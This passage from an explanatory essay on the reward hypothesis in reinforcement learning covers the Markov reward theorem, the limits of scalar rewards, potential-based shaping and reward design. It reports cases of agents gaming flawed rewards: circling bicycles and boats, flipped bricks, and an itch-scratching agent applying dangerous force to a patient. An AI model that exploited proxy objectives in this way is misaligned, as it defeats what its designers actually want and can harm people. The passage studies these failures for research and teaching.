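If a morning has a utility of 3 and the whole day has a utility of 5, the agent gets a reward of 3 for the morning and 2 for the afternoon. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so in a loose sense the first four axioms are enough to make the reward hypothesis true.

The reward for an action may depend on everything that happened before it, but an ordinary reward function, R(s, a), uses only the current state and action. Bowling and colleagues point out that someone with a limited memory may be unable to calculate a reward that depends on the whole history.

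They therefore add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Take a first step t and two ways, A and B, in which things might continue. The step can shrink the difference between A and B, but only by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that is the same for every A and B:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

For example, suppose that γ(t) = 1 and the step is an hour's wait. You have an equal chance of going to a concert or to the dentist, and one of the two would come after the wait. The axiom requires you to be indifferent to which one is delayed. Someone who doesn't mind waiting for a concert but dreads waiting for the dentist violates it.

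Now let B be the history in which nothing more happens, give it a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step on its own. The equation becomes:

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

So the utility of a history is the first reward plus a discount times the utility of the rest. If the first step has a reward of 2 and a discount of 0.9, and the rest has a utility of 5, the whole history has a utility of 6.5. Applying the same rule repeatedly to the rest of the history gives the discounted return. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward function and discount represent them in this way, a result called the *Markov reward theorem*.

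Under the theorem, the discount factor γ is also part of the goal, because the preferences determine it. Engineers often treat γ instead as a setting they can adjust to help an agent learn. The theorem also allows γ to vary from step to step. For example, a step that takes an hour might need a lower γ than one that takes a second. Most reinforcement learning uses the same γ throughout, so even a goal that satisfies all five axioms may not fit the usual set-up.

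Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had reached almost the same formula a year earlier with an axiom they call memorylessness. Under this axiom, your preference between A and B from where you are now shouldn't depend on how you got there. Their formula gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier for everything that follows. Their multiplier can be larger than 1, so a step can make the future count for more, like doubling the stakes in backgammon. They need a stronger axiom than memorylessness to get a plain sum of rewards, with no multipliers.

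### Keeping to one side

Some simple goals satisfy the first four axioms but not the fifth. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the example of always moving in the same direction on a grid, no matter which direction it is.

They show the problem with only two states. In a slightly adapted version, a robot goes down corridor 1 and then corridor 2, and keeps to the left or the right in each. The designer wants it to take the same action in both. Without discounting, the four possible policies have these returns:

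| Corridor 1 | Corridor 2 | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | yes | R(1, left) + R(2, left) |
| right | right | yes | R(1, right) + R(2, right) |
| left | right | no | R(1, left) + R(2, right) |
| right | left | no | R(1, right) + R(2, left) |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the sum of all four rewards, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If the acceptable policies tie for the highest return, the unacceptable ones must have that return too. A reward of 1 for keeping left in either corridor gives left–left a return of 2, the mixed policies 1, and right–right 0. Discounting the second corridor's rewards doesn't help, because it changes both sums equally.

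The fifth axiom fails here because the better action in corridor 2 depends on what the robot did in corridor 1. Under the axiom, the first step can shrink the difference between left and right but can't reverse it. In a shorter article for DeepMind's website, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe a similar goal of going all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the agent was already going.

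To see how often a set of acceptable policies has no matching reward, Abel and colleagues generated random sets, 200 at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward. This was more common when the policies in a set differed widely. But a random set of policies isn't much like a goal that anyone has, so we can't infer from these results how many real goals have no matching reward.

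The answer also depends on what the designer needs the reward to achieve. If the designer only wants to make one particular policy the best, and that policy involves no randomness, it always works to reward the agent with 1 when it does what the policy would do and 0 otherwise. This is not much help to a designer who doesn't already know the right behaviour.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter standard, under which the reward must rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. Their reason is that an agent in a complicated environment will rarely find the best policy, and a reward that is right only about the best policy may rank the ones the agent does find in the wrong order. By this standard, many more goals have no matching reward.

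### Risks and limits

A cautious goal may break the fifth axiom or the third, and which one it breaks matters a lot. Skalse and Abate compare a guaranteed reward of 5 with a 50% chance of 11 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, but a cautious designer may still prefer the guaranteed 5. One way to describe this preference is to define utility as the square root of the total reward. The guaranteed 5 then has a utility of 2.24, while the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66.

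This goal satisfies the first four axioms, but an ordinary reward function can't express it. Skalse and Abate prove that if two reward functions put all possible histories in the same order, one return must be a stretched or shifted version of the other, at least when γ is 0.5 or more. Taking a square root does more than stretch or shift the return, so this result rules it out. Going from 0 to 5 should earn the agent 2.24, but going from 5 to 10 should earn it only 0.93, so the reward has to depend on how much the agent has already collected.

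Silver and colleagues wrote that a single reward can represent risk-averse utilities. This is true if the state includes the running total of rewards, but not if the reward depends only on what is happening now.

Other attitudes to risk are harder to save. The economist Maurice Allais described two choices in 1953, which are usually given with numbers like these:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
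| First choice | £1 million for certain | 89% chance of £1 million, 10% chance of £5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of £1 million | 10% chance of £5 million |

Many people pick A in the first choice and B in the second. But the two choices differ only in an 89% chance of an outcome that A and B share, which is £1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence therefore requires picking the same option both times. No utilities fit this pattern of choices, so no reward does either, even if it depends on the whole history.

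Limits on probabilities cause the same problem. Suppose that a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping the chance of a late arrival at 10% or below (these numbers are invented):

| | Chance of being late | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 5% | £10 |
| Route B | 15% | £12 |
| Half A, half a trip that is never late and earns £8 | 2.5% | £9 |
| Half B, half the same trip | 7.5% | £10 |

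Route B is over the limit, so the company prefers A. When each route is mixed with the safe trip, both mixtures are within the limit, and the company prefers the one containing B. This reversal violates independence. A fine for every late arrival would satisfy independence, but it would express a different goal, because high enough earnings could justify any number of late arrivals.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies this point to living things. An animal can have many drives and still fit the reward hypothesis, because a formula can combine hunger and thirst into one number, and the state can include how hungry the animal is. The hypothesis has trouble with drives that set a minimum, such as getting at least a certain amount of food on average.

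### Values that resist comparison

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) worry more about completeness. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, they ask how anyone could put happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast, on the same scale. A reward function must do so, because it gives every history a number, and any two numbers can be compared.

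A small improvement to one option can show whether a person who can't choose is indifferent or has incomplete preferences. If you like two jobs equally, an extra £100 a year should be enough to make you choose the one that offers it. Someone torn between becoming a nurse and becoming a musician may find that the £100 changes nothing, in which case their preferences are incomplete. A designer can still pick numbers for the two careers, but will then be settling a question that the person had left open.

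A designer may also be able to compare two values but refuse to trade one for the other. Suppose a self-driving car should put safety first, so that no saving of time justifies any extra chance of a crash. This violates continuity. Arriving early is better than arriving on time, which is better than crashing, but no gamble between arriving early and crashing is exactly as good as arriving on time.

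Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for each minute saved and −1,000 for a crash. A one-in-a-million chance of a crash lowers the expected reward by 0.001, while saving one second raises it by about 0.017, so the car should take the risk. A larger penalty makes the acceptable risk smaller but never zero. Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from trivial cases, no single reward can rank every policy in this "safety first" way.

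This may matter less in practice. If a task has finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty will give the same best policy as the strict rule. But the designer has to know a good deal about the environment to tell how large the penalty must be.

### One number or several?

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied to Silver and his colleagues that an agent should receive several rewards at once, one for each objective (a *vector*), instead of a single number (a *scalar*). A designer can always turn a vector into a scalar by multiplying each reward by a weight and adding the results, but this rules out some reasonable compromises between objectives.

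Suppose that a robot helps two people and has three possible policies:

| Policy | Help for Ann | Help for Ben | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help only Ann | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Help only Ben | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Help both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the weights add up to 1, helping both scores 4 whatever the weights are, and at least one of the other policies scores 5 or more. So no weighting makes helping both the best policy. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if an ordinary scalar reward can express a way of trading off several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards can express it too.

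The robot could also toss a coin each morning to decide whom to help. Ann and Ben would then each get 5 on average, which is better than 4, but one of them would get nothing each day. The designer has to decide whether balance means neglecting neither person on any day or neglecting neither on average. If it applies to every day, the utility of a day can be the smaller of the two amounts of help. This satisfies the first four axioms, and a single reward can express it if the state includes how much help each person has received so far that day. If it applies only on average, the designer prefers a coin toss between two policies to either policy alone, which violates independence. No single reward can express this goal, however much the agent remembers.

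Several rewards used together can specify sets of policies that a single reward can't. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that they can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In the two-corridor example, one reward could give +1 for keeping left in corridor 1 and −1 for keeping left in corridor 2, and a second reward could do the opposite. If the designer requires both totals to be at least 0, only left–left and right–right meet the requirement.

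Silver and his colleagues regard problems with several objectives as special cases, and argue that a solution to the general problem of maximizing reward would cover them. Vamplew and colleagues reply that vector rewards are the general case, because a single reward is a vector of length one. That is mathematically correct, but an agent also needs a rule for choosing between vectors such as (10, 0) and (4, 4). If the rule satisfies the first four axioms, a single utility can replace it. If it breaks independence, its users have to accept choices like the taxi company's, where adding the same safe trip to both options reverses the preference. A strict "safety first" rule breaks only continuity, so it avoids such reversals, but no single utility can replace it.

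Vamplew and his colleagues have a better practical argument. An agent that keeps its rewards separate can learn about all of them at the same time. If its owner later decides that Ben matters more than Ann, it can adapt almost at once, while an agent that has only ever received the combined score may have to learn again. This is a good reason to use several rewards even when one would be enough to express the goal.

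### What memory can fix

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that many of these goals need only a better description of the state. In the corridor example, corridor 2 becomes two states, "corridor 2 after keeping left" and "corridor 2 after keeping right", and the robot gets a reward of 1 for matching its earlier choice. For the cautious gambler, the state includes the running total. Bowling and colleagues mention a general method of this kind, which several of them helped develop in 2022.

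Memory can require a huge number of states if the goal depends on a long history. An agent that makes 20 choices between two actions can produce more than a million different sequences, and if the order matters, each may need its own state. Q-learning's guarantee requires the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly, but with such detailed states it will hardly ever return to the same one. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason for studying rewards that don't depend on history.

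Even if the designer keeps the records and sends the robot its rewards, the robot can't learn to do the right thing unless it also remembers what it did in corridor 1. Without that memory, keeping left in corridor 2 will sometimes earn it 1 and sometimes 0, for no reason it can detect.

Memory doesn't help with goals that break completeness, independence or continuity, because those goals have no utility function. It also doesn't help with what Skalse and Abate call *modal* tasks, which depend on what an agent could do as well as on what it does. Their example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". A cleaning robot might be at the top of a step that it can go down but not up. Going down is fine in a house with a ramp but a mistake in a house without one, even though the robot's state and action may be identical in both.

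Skalse and Abate prove that in any one environment some reward expresses a modal task, but that no single reward expresses it in every environment unless the modal part makes no real difference. The designer would therefore have to work out in advance which places the robot can return from, and reinforcement learning is supposed to make that unnecessary. Skalse and Abate also point out that specialised algorithms can already handle some modal tasks, as well as some tasks with limits on risk or several objectives. An agent may therefore be able to learn to achieve a goal even if it doesn't fit a reward.

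Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want researchers to know what they give up when they write a goal as a reward, and to consider other ways of describing goals, such as constraints or logical rules. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further. It calls the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress on long tasks made of many parts, such as finishing a Zelda video game, and uses goals and constraints instead. But this objection is mainly about planning. A reward of 1 for finishing the game expresses the goal, but nobody knows how to break the resulting values down into parts that an agent can solve separately and reuse.

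### A reward that nobody can write down

Even when a goal satisfies all five axioms, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable reward exists, and the designer still has to find it. Bowling and his colleagues give an efficient procedure for constructing the reward from the preferences. To use it for a real goal, the designer needs consistent answers to questions like how much risk of breaking a plate is acceptable to finish the washing-up a minute sooner.

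Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that takes a complete description of a finite environment and a list of the acceptable policies, and either finds a matching reward or reports that none exists. The corridors have only four possible policies, but an environment with 20 states and two actions has over a million, and a designer who could list the acceptable ones would hardly need an agent to discover them. They also show that a goal may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know exactly where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to choose the right reward.

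*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a true reward function captures the designer's preferences over outcomes but is too complex to write down exactly. The agent therefore maximizes a proxy that only approximates the true reward. This model is consistent with the reward hypothesis, since it assumes the goal can be expressed as a reward, but the agent still works towards something other than what its designer wants.

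## Why is it hard to write a reward that captures what is wanted?

The most faithful reward a designer can write is often 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Researchers call such a reward *sparse* because the agent rarely receives anything. An agent that never succeeds by chance has nothing to learn from. A *dense* reward gives feedback at most steps, for instance when the agent gets closer to a target. The agent then learns faster, but it may find a way to collect the reward without reaching the target.

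In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The agent controlled six joints and three fingers, and each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds. An arm that moves at random will almost never stack two bricks in that time. In an easier version, the arm started with the brick in its gripper and got a reward of 1 only for stacking it. Even then, a standard algorithm seemed to have made no progress after a million steps, or about 6,700 attempts.

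A designer can help an agent learn without changing its reward. When Popov and colleagues had the algorithm update its networks 40 times per step instead of once, it found its first successful policies for the easier version of the task after about 1,300 attempts. On the full task, they also started the arm in states from successful runs, which cut the experience it needed from just under ten million steps to about one million. But a designer may have no successful runs to start from, and may be tempted to reward partial progress, as Skinner did with his pigeon.

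### Three shortcuts

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course,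 its average score was 20% higher than human players' scores.

In the third case, a version of the Lego task, the reward depended on the height of a brick's underside, because the underside is higher when the brick is on top of another. The agent raised the underside by turning the brick upside down instead of stacking it.

| What the designers wanted | What earned the reward | What the agent did |
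|---|---|---|
| Ride the bicycle to the goal | Moving towards the goal | Rode in circles |
| Finish the boat race quickly | Hitting targets | Circled in a lagoon |
| Stack one brick on another | Height of the brick's underside | Flipped the brick over |

The learning algorithms worked properly in all three cases. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, object to the term "reward hacking" because it blames the agent for correctly optimizing a flawed reward function.

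The rewards were plausible. A player who races well will hit plenty of targets, and the underside of a stacked brick is raised. The designers rewarded something that accompanies success in the behaviour they imagined, but the agents found other behaviour that earned the reward without succeeding.

### Bonuses that cancel out

In the year after the bicycle paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses for progress are safe to add. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be any rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it gets the ordinary reward plus a bonus of

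F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the bonus is simply the rise in potential. An agent that comes back to where it started has to give back everything it gained on the way. Around a loop of three states, the bonuses are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)] = 0

For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Suppose that the goal is 1,000 metres away, that the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, and that the original reward was 1 for each metre of progress (these numbers are invented, and the distances are rounded):

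| Quarter of the circle | Distance to the goal | Original reward | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 → 970 m | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 970 → 940 m | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 940 → 970 m | 0 | −30 |
| 4 | 970 → 1,000 m | 0 | −30 |
| Whole lap | | 60 | 0 |

Under the original reward, the agent earns 1,000 for riding straight to the goal, but it can earn more by riding 17 laps. With the potential-based bonus, it earns nothing for any number of laps.

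With discounting, the bonuses around a single loop no longer cancel exactly. Over the agent's whole future, however, each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted with the same weight on departure, so only the first state's potential is left over. Every policy's return therefore falls by Φ(s₀), and their ranking does not change.

The seven-cell corridor shows how this can help. With γ = 0.9, give cells 0, 1, 2 and 3 potentials of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and give everything else, including the exits, a potential of 0:

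| | Return without bonuses | Bonus for the first step | Return with bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left exit | 0.9 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Right exit | 1.458 | 0.8 | 0.458 |

Both returns fall by 1, so the right exit is still better by the same margin. But the agent now gets a hint on its first step. The exits need a potential of 0 because the agent never leaves them, so nothing would cancel the bonus from the last step.

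Keeping the policies in the same order doesn't guarantee fast learning, and a bad potential can slow it down. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potentials as its value estimates. So potential-based shaping gives the agent a first guess at the values. The ideal guess would be the optimal values V∗, but a designer who knew those wouldn't need to train the agent. With V∗ as the potential, the best action in each state would bring an average reward of 0, bonus included, and every worse action would bring less.

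*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that this condition cannot be relaxed. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the reward can make the wrong policy best, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best under the original reward, so it can't repair an original reward that is wrong. The boat is on the border between bad shaping and a wrong original reward. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as badly chosen shaping, added to the real aim of finishing quickly. On that view, a potential-based bonus would have solved the problem. But the researchers who trained the boat used the game's score as the whole reward. If that score includes nothing for finishing quickly, there was no correct reward for the shaping to preserve.

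### How researchers design rewards

More than twenty years after potential-based shaping was introduced, Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They judged that 13 used shaping rewards, such as those for staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These are reasonable habits, but a good driver will change lanes to keep away from someone behaving unpredictably.

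Eight of the ten papers the team studied in detail used shaping. None of the eight explicitly separated its shaping from the true reward or discussed any guarantee that the shaping was safe, and only one discussed the harm it could do. In that paper, on a racing game, the car failed to take the best line partly because its reward kept it in the middle of the track.

Knox and colleagues also tested the rewards by comparing the return for a car that stays parked with the return for a car that sets off and crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to calculate both returns. In seven of those nine, the crash had the higher return, which can happen if the reward for progress before the crash is larger than the penalty for crashing.

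The other two rewards had trouble with a test that involves chance. An example from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, gives a successful trip a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. That looks sensible, because the crash is much the worst. But driving has the higher expected return whenever

(1 − p) × 10 − p × 50 > 0,

where p is the chance of a crash, so the agent should set off even if it crashes on nearly one trip in six. Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine driving papers and compared the results with human accident rates. By their rough estimate, even the most cautious reward would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. (One of the nine was for the racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

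The obvious remedy is a much bigger penalty. If the car in the example should stay parked unless it crashes on fewer than one trip in 100,000, the penalty for a crash has to be about a million. But a car that is still learning crashes far more often than that, so it may learn never to move, which is the correct choice at its current skill. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. As with sparse and dense rewards, the reward that correctly describes the task isn't the easiest one to learn from.

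Eight of the ten groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, looked at what it did, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied. Muslimani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most practitioners still work this way.

A reward designed by trial and error can fit the circumstances of the trials too closely. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, a 2023 paper by Serena Booth, Knox and others, examines this problem. Muslimani and colleagues, including Booth and Knox, explain that a designer can unintentionally build a reward around one algorithm or one version of the environment. The corridor agent goes to the exit on the right if γ is 0.72 and the one on the left if γ is 0.70, so a designer who has tested only 0.72 could easily think that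 the reward guarantees the exit on the right. Readers therefore need to know the settings used with a reward, but only one of the ten driving papers fully described its reward, its discount factor, the length of its time steps and the conditions for ending an episode. Knox and colleagues had to ask the other nine research teams for the missing details.

### Better agents, worse behaviour

Trial and error can also fail to reveal loopholes that an agent finds only after longer training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they used to test the reward, which would make the final agent better at getting reward.

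Here is an invented example. A robot vacuum cleaner gets a reward of 1 for each gram of dust it picks up. Three agents, each better than the last at collecting reward, clean the same room:

| Agent | Dust picked up (reward) | Dust removed from the room |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 5 g | 5 g |
| Competent | 10 g | 10 g |
| Very good | 50 g | 0 g |

The third agent has learned to empty its bag on the floor and pick up the same dust again. A designer who had tested only the first two agents would have seen reward and cleanliness rise together, and might reasonably have expected more training to make the room even cleaner.

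Alexander Pan and colleagues studied such failures in a 2022 paper, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Good behaviour from a weak agent is poor evidence about what a stronger one will do with the same reward. The stronger agent may exploit a flaw that the weak one missed, or it may find a better way to do what the designer wanted. A flaw that no policy can exploit will do no harm, however good the agent is.

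In 2022, Joar Skalse and three colleagues asked in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* whether any kind of imperfect reward is safe to optimize however hard the agent tries, and their answer was discouraging. They call a true reward and its proxy a *hackable* pair if some change of policy raises the return under the proxy but lowers it under the true reward. If the agent can use any policy, including random ones, two rewards that rank policies differently are always hackable unless one of them is constant, and a constant reward can't guide the agent.

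To see why, take the soda-can robot, which gets 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue. Suppose that the designer mistakenly writes −2 for a rescue, and that the robot can choose between these two policies:

| Policy | Cans per day | Rescues per day | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Reckless | 15 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each can it collects and a penalty each time it needs rescuing. Collecting five more cans but needing two more rescues raises its return if the penalty is 2, and lowers it if the penalty is 3. A return is the sum of how often each event happens multiplied by its reward, so if two reward functions weigh events differently against each other, some trade will raise the return under one and lower it under the other. The agent can nearly always make a small trade of this kind, because random policies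 let it mix its behaviour in any proportion.

The theorem counts two rewards as hackable if they disagree, however slightly, about any two policies, including bad ones that no trained agent would use. The two soda-can rewards might still have the same best policy. The theorem also depends on allowing every policy. If the agent is limited to finitely many policies, or to policies without randomness, there are always some useful pairs of rewards that aren't hackable. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee for imperfect rewards, but it doesn't show that a particular one will fail.

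Later research has mostly looked for ways to detect a bad reward or limit the damage it does. Skalse and Abate later showed that some goals have no ordinary reward function for designers to approximate, which is another reason for caution.

### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed one remedy. An agent should treat its reward as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than take it literally, and should consider which situations the designer had in mind when writing it.

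In one example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the ground to be dirt and grass, and wants the robot to keep off the grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it. Her tests included no lava, so the robot should infer that her reward would have worked equally well in them whether she liked lava, hated it or didn't care.

The agent assumes that a designer whose true reward is r∗ is more likely to write a reward r̃ if r̃ leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

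P(r̃ | r∗) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that r̃ produces in training)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each possible true reward is, given the one the designer wrote.

It then has to decide what to do with its uncertainty. Suppose that each step costs 1, that a six-step route crosses one square of lava, and that a ten-step route avoids it. The agent thinks that lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10:

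| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −16 | −6 | 4 | −6 | −16 |
| Around it | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

An agent that chooses its route by averaging over the rewards it considers possible will walk into the lava, just as it would if it had no uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their agent choose the route with the highest reward in the worst case.

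They tested this on small grids where about 5% of the squares were lava, after training on grids with none. Their agent avoided lava much more reliably than one that took the reward literally, even when the designer had given it no way of recognising lava and it had only raw sensor readings. It did less well when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

These conditions favoured the method. The true reward was a simple weighted sum, and the agent could plan its whole route explicitly. The researchers chose the faulty rewards at random or set them by hand, so nobody had to write a reward for a real task. The method also makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would walk around a pot of gold too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the agent would eventually have to ask the designer about such surprises.

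### Scoring a reward before using it

Another approach is to check a reward before training anything on it. Muslimani and colleagues introduced a score for this in 2025, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. Someone who knows the task looks at pairs of attempts, such as two landings of a spacecraft, and says which is better. The score then measures how often the reward function agrees. If there are no ties, it is

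(agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

The score ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for perfect agreement, and a reward that agrees on 12 out of 15 pairs gets 0.6. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score as long as all the attempts begin from the same distribution of starting states.

Eleven people who work with reinforcement learning tried the score on a task called Hungry-Thirsty. Booth and her colleagues had used the same task earlier, and practitioners had struggled to set just four numbers in it. This time, the participants chose between finished reward functions. They picked one that trained a good agent 41% more often with the score than when they saw only the reward functions, and 82% of them preferred having it.

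Writing a reward is harder than choosing one, so Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a second study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing on a pad. Everyone could see the returns their weights gave to 15 pairs of video clips, and six also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on the finished rewards from those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the others.

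That is a big difference, but it comes from very few people. The group without the score had five members, and their average success rate was 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20. Those figures are only possible if one person wrote a reward that nearly always worked and the other four wrote rewards that almost never did. If one more person had succeeded, the group's average would have doubled. The score didn't save much work either. People adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

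A high score also reflects only the pairs that somebody compared. If no clip contains lava, a reward that doesn't account for lava can still get a perfect score.

### Rewards written by language models

Since about 2023, researchers have used language models to automate the trial and error of writing rewards. In a method called Eureka, a language model takes a task description and the simulator's code and writes several reward functions as short programs. The system trains an agent on each one, keeps the reward whose agent did best, and gives the model training statistics so that it can write an improved version.

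*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows why it helps to try several rewards. In one round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm has to press a button, the model wrote eight rewards that all passed the initial checks. The agent with the best reward pressed the button 89% of the time, and the agent with the worst never did. According to the paper, rewards from such methods typically far surpass human-written ones. But of the 30 design choices it tested, some from earlier methods and some new, only four clearly helped.

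Language models write much worse rewards without the training runs. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked a model to write rewards for setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to diabetes patients and driving on a highway. Even when the model received an extremely detailed description of the right reward, the reward it wrote was often no closer to the right one than when it received no description.

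They did better by splitting the job in two. One language model played a person affected by the decision, and another interviewed it to find a few things worth measuring, such as the share of the population in a critical condition. The system then used preferences between imagined outcomes to learn how much weight to give each one. The resulting rewards were closer to the right ones on all three tasks. However, the preferences came from the right reward or from a language model, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with people.

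Many methods that train agents, including Eureka, also need someone to have already written a measure of success, which they use to choose among rewards. The designer's problem then moves from specifying the reward to specifying the measure. Singh, Lewis and Barto drew the same distinction between an animal's rewards and its evolutionary fitness, but in engineering a person has to define the fitness.

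*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* contains good evidence that an agent can earn a high reward without behaving as wanted. Two of the researchers watched videos of trained agents and rated how well they did the task and how naturally they moved. On simple robot-arm tasks, their ratings of success mostly matched the benchmark's scores, with a correlation of 0.78. On tasks with a humanoid robot, the correlation was only 0.26. Nine of 67 agents got more than 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple programs by hand that got similar rewards, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place.

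Using two raters who already know the research question isn't ideal. An odd gait also isn't necessarily a failure, since hopping may be fine if the designer only cares that the robot gets across the room. The behaviour of an agent that learned to scratch a patient's itch is harder to excuse. It scored well on the benchmark, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

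The paper suggests that better search will widen this gap unless the measure of success includes how the agent should behave, but this is still a hypothesis. Using another AI model to judge the videos would not easily solve the problem, because force is hard to see on video.

### When careful engineering is enough

Most of these failures are arguably easy to fix. Penalising the bicycle for riding away and checking which way up the brick is would remove those two loopholes. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They think this may be because the designers had already found them by trial and error and changed the rewards.

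Dense rewards also work well for many narrow tasks. Popov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two real robot arms, sharing their experience, learned to open a door in about two hours. One part of the reward measured the distance from the arm's hook to the handle, and the other measured how far the door was from the desired angle. The simulated Lego arm, with its own shaping rewards, learned to grasp and stack reliably.

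In all these tasks, the designer can measure success directly, and a person watching can see at once if the arm has done something silly. The arm and the door started in the same position every time, so the agent had little chance to meet anything its designer hadn't considered. Mistakes during training do little harm, especially in a simulator. Under these conditions, a reward only has to be good enough for the policies that training will find, not right about every possible policy. If it isn't good enough, the designer can change it and try again.

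For driving on public roads, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' comfort and the effects on everyone else. If a reward function leaves one of these out, doing badly on it does not in itself lower the reward. The right balance between them may also vary from place to place. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) concludes that there is no universal solution and that designers have to choose their tools for each application. For a task like answering questions from the public, it is hard even to say which quantities a hand-written reward should measure.

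## How does RLHF learn a reward from human judgements?

People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they can't write down what makes an answer good. RLHF turns these comparisons into a reward without requiring people to explain their choices.

### Learning from demonstrations and from praise

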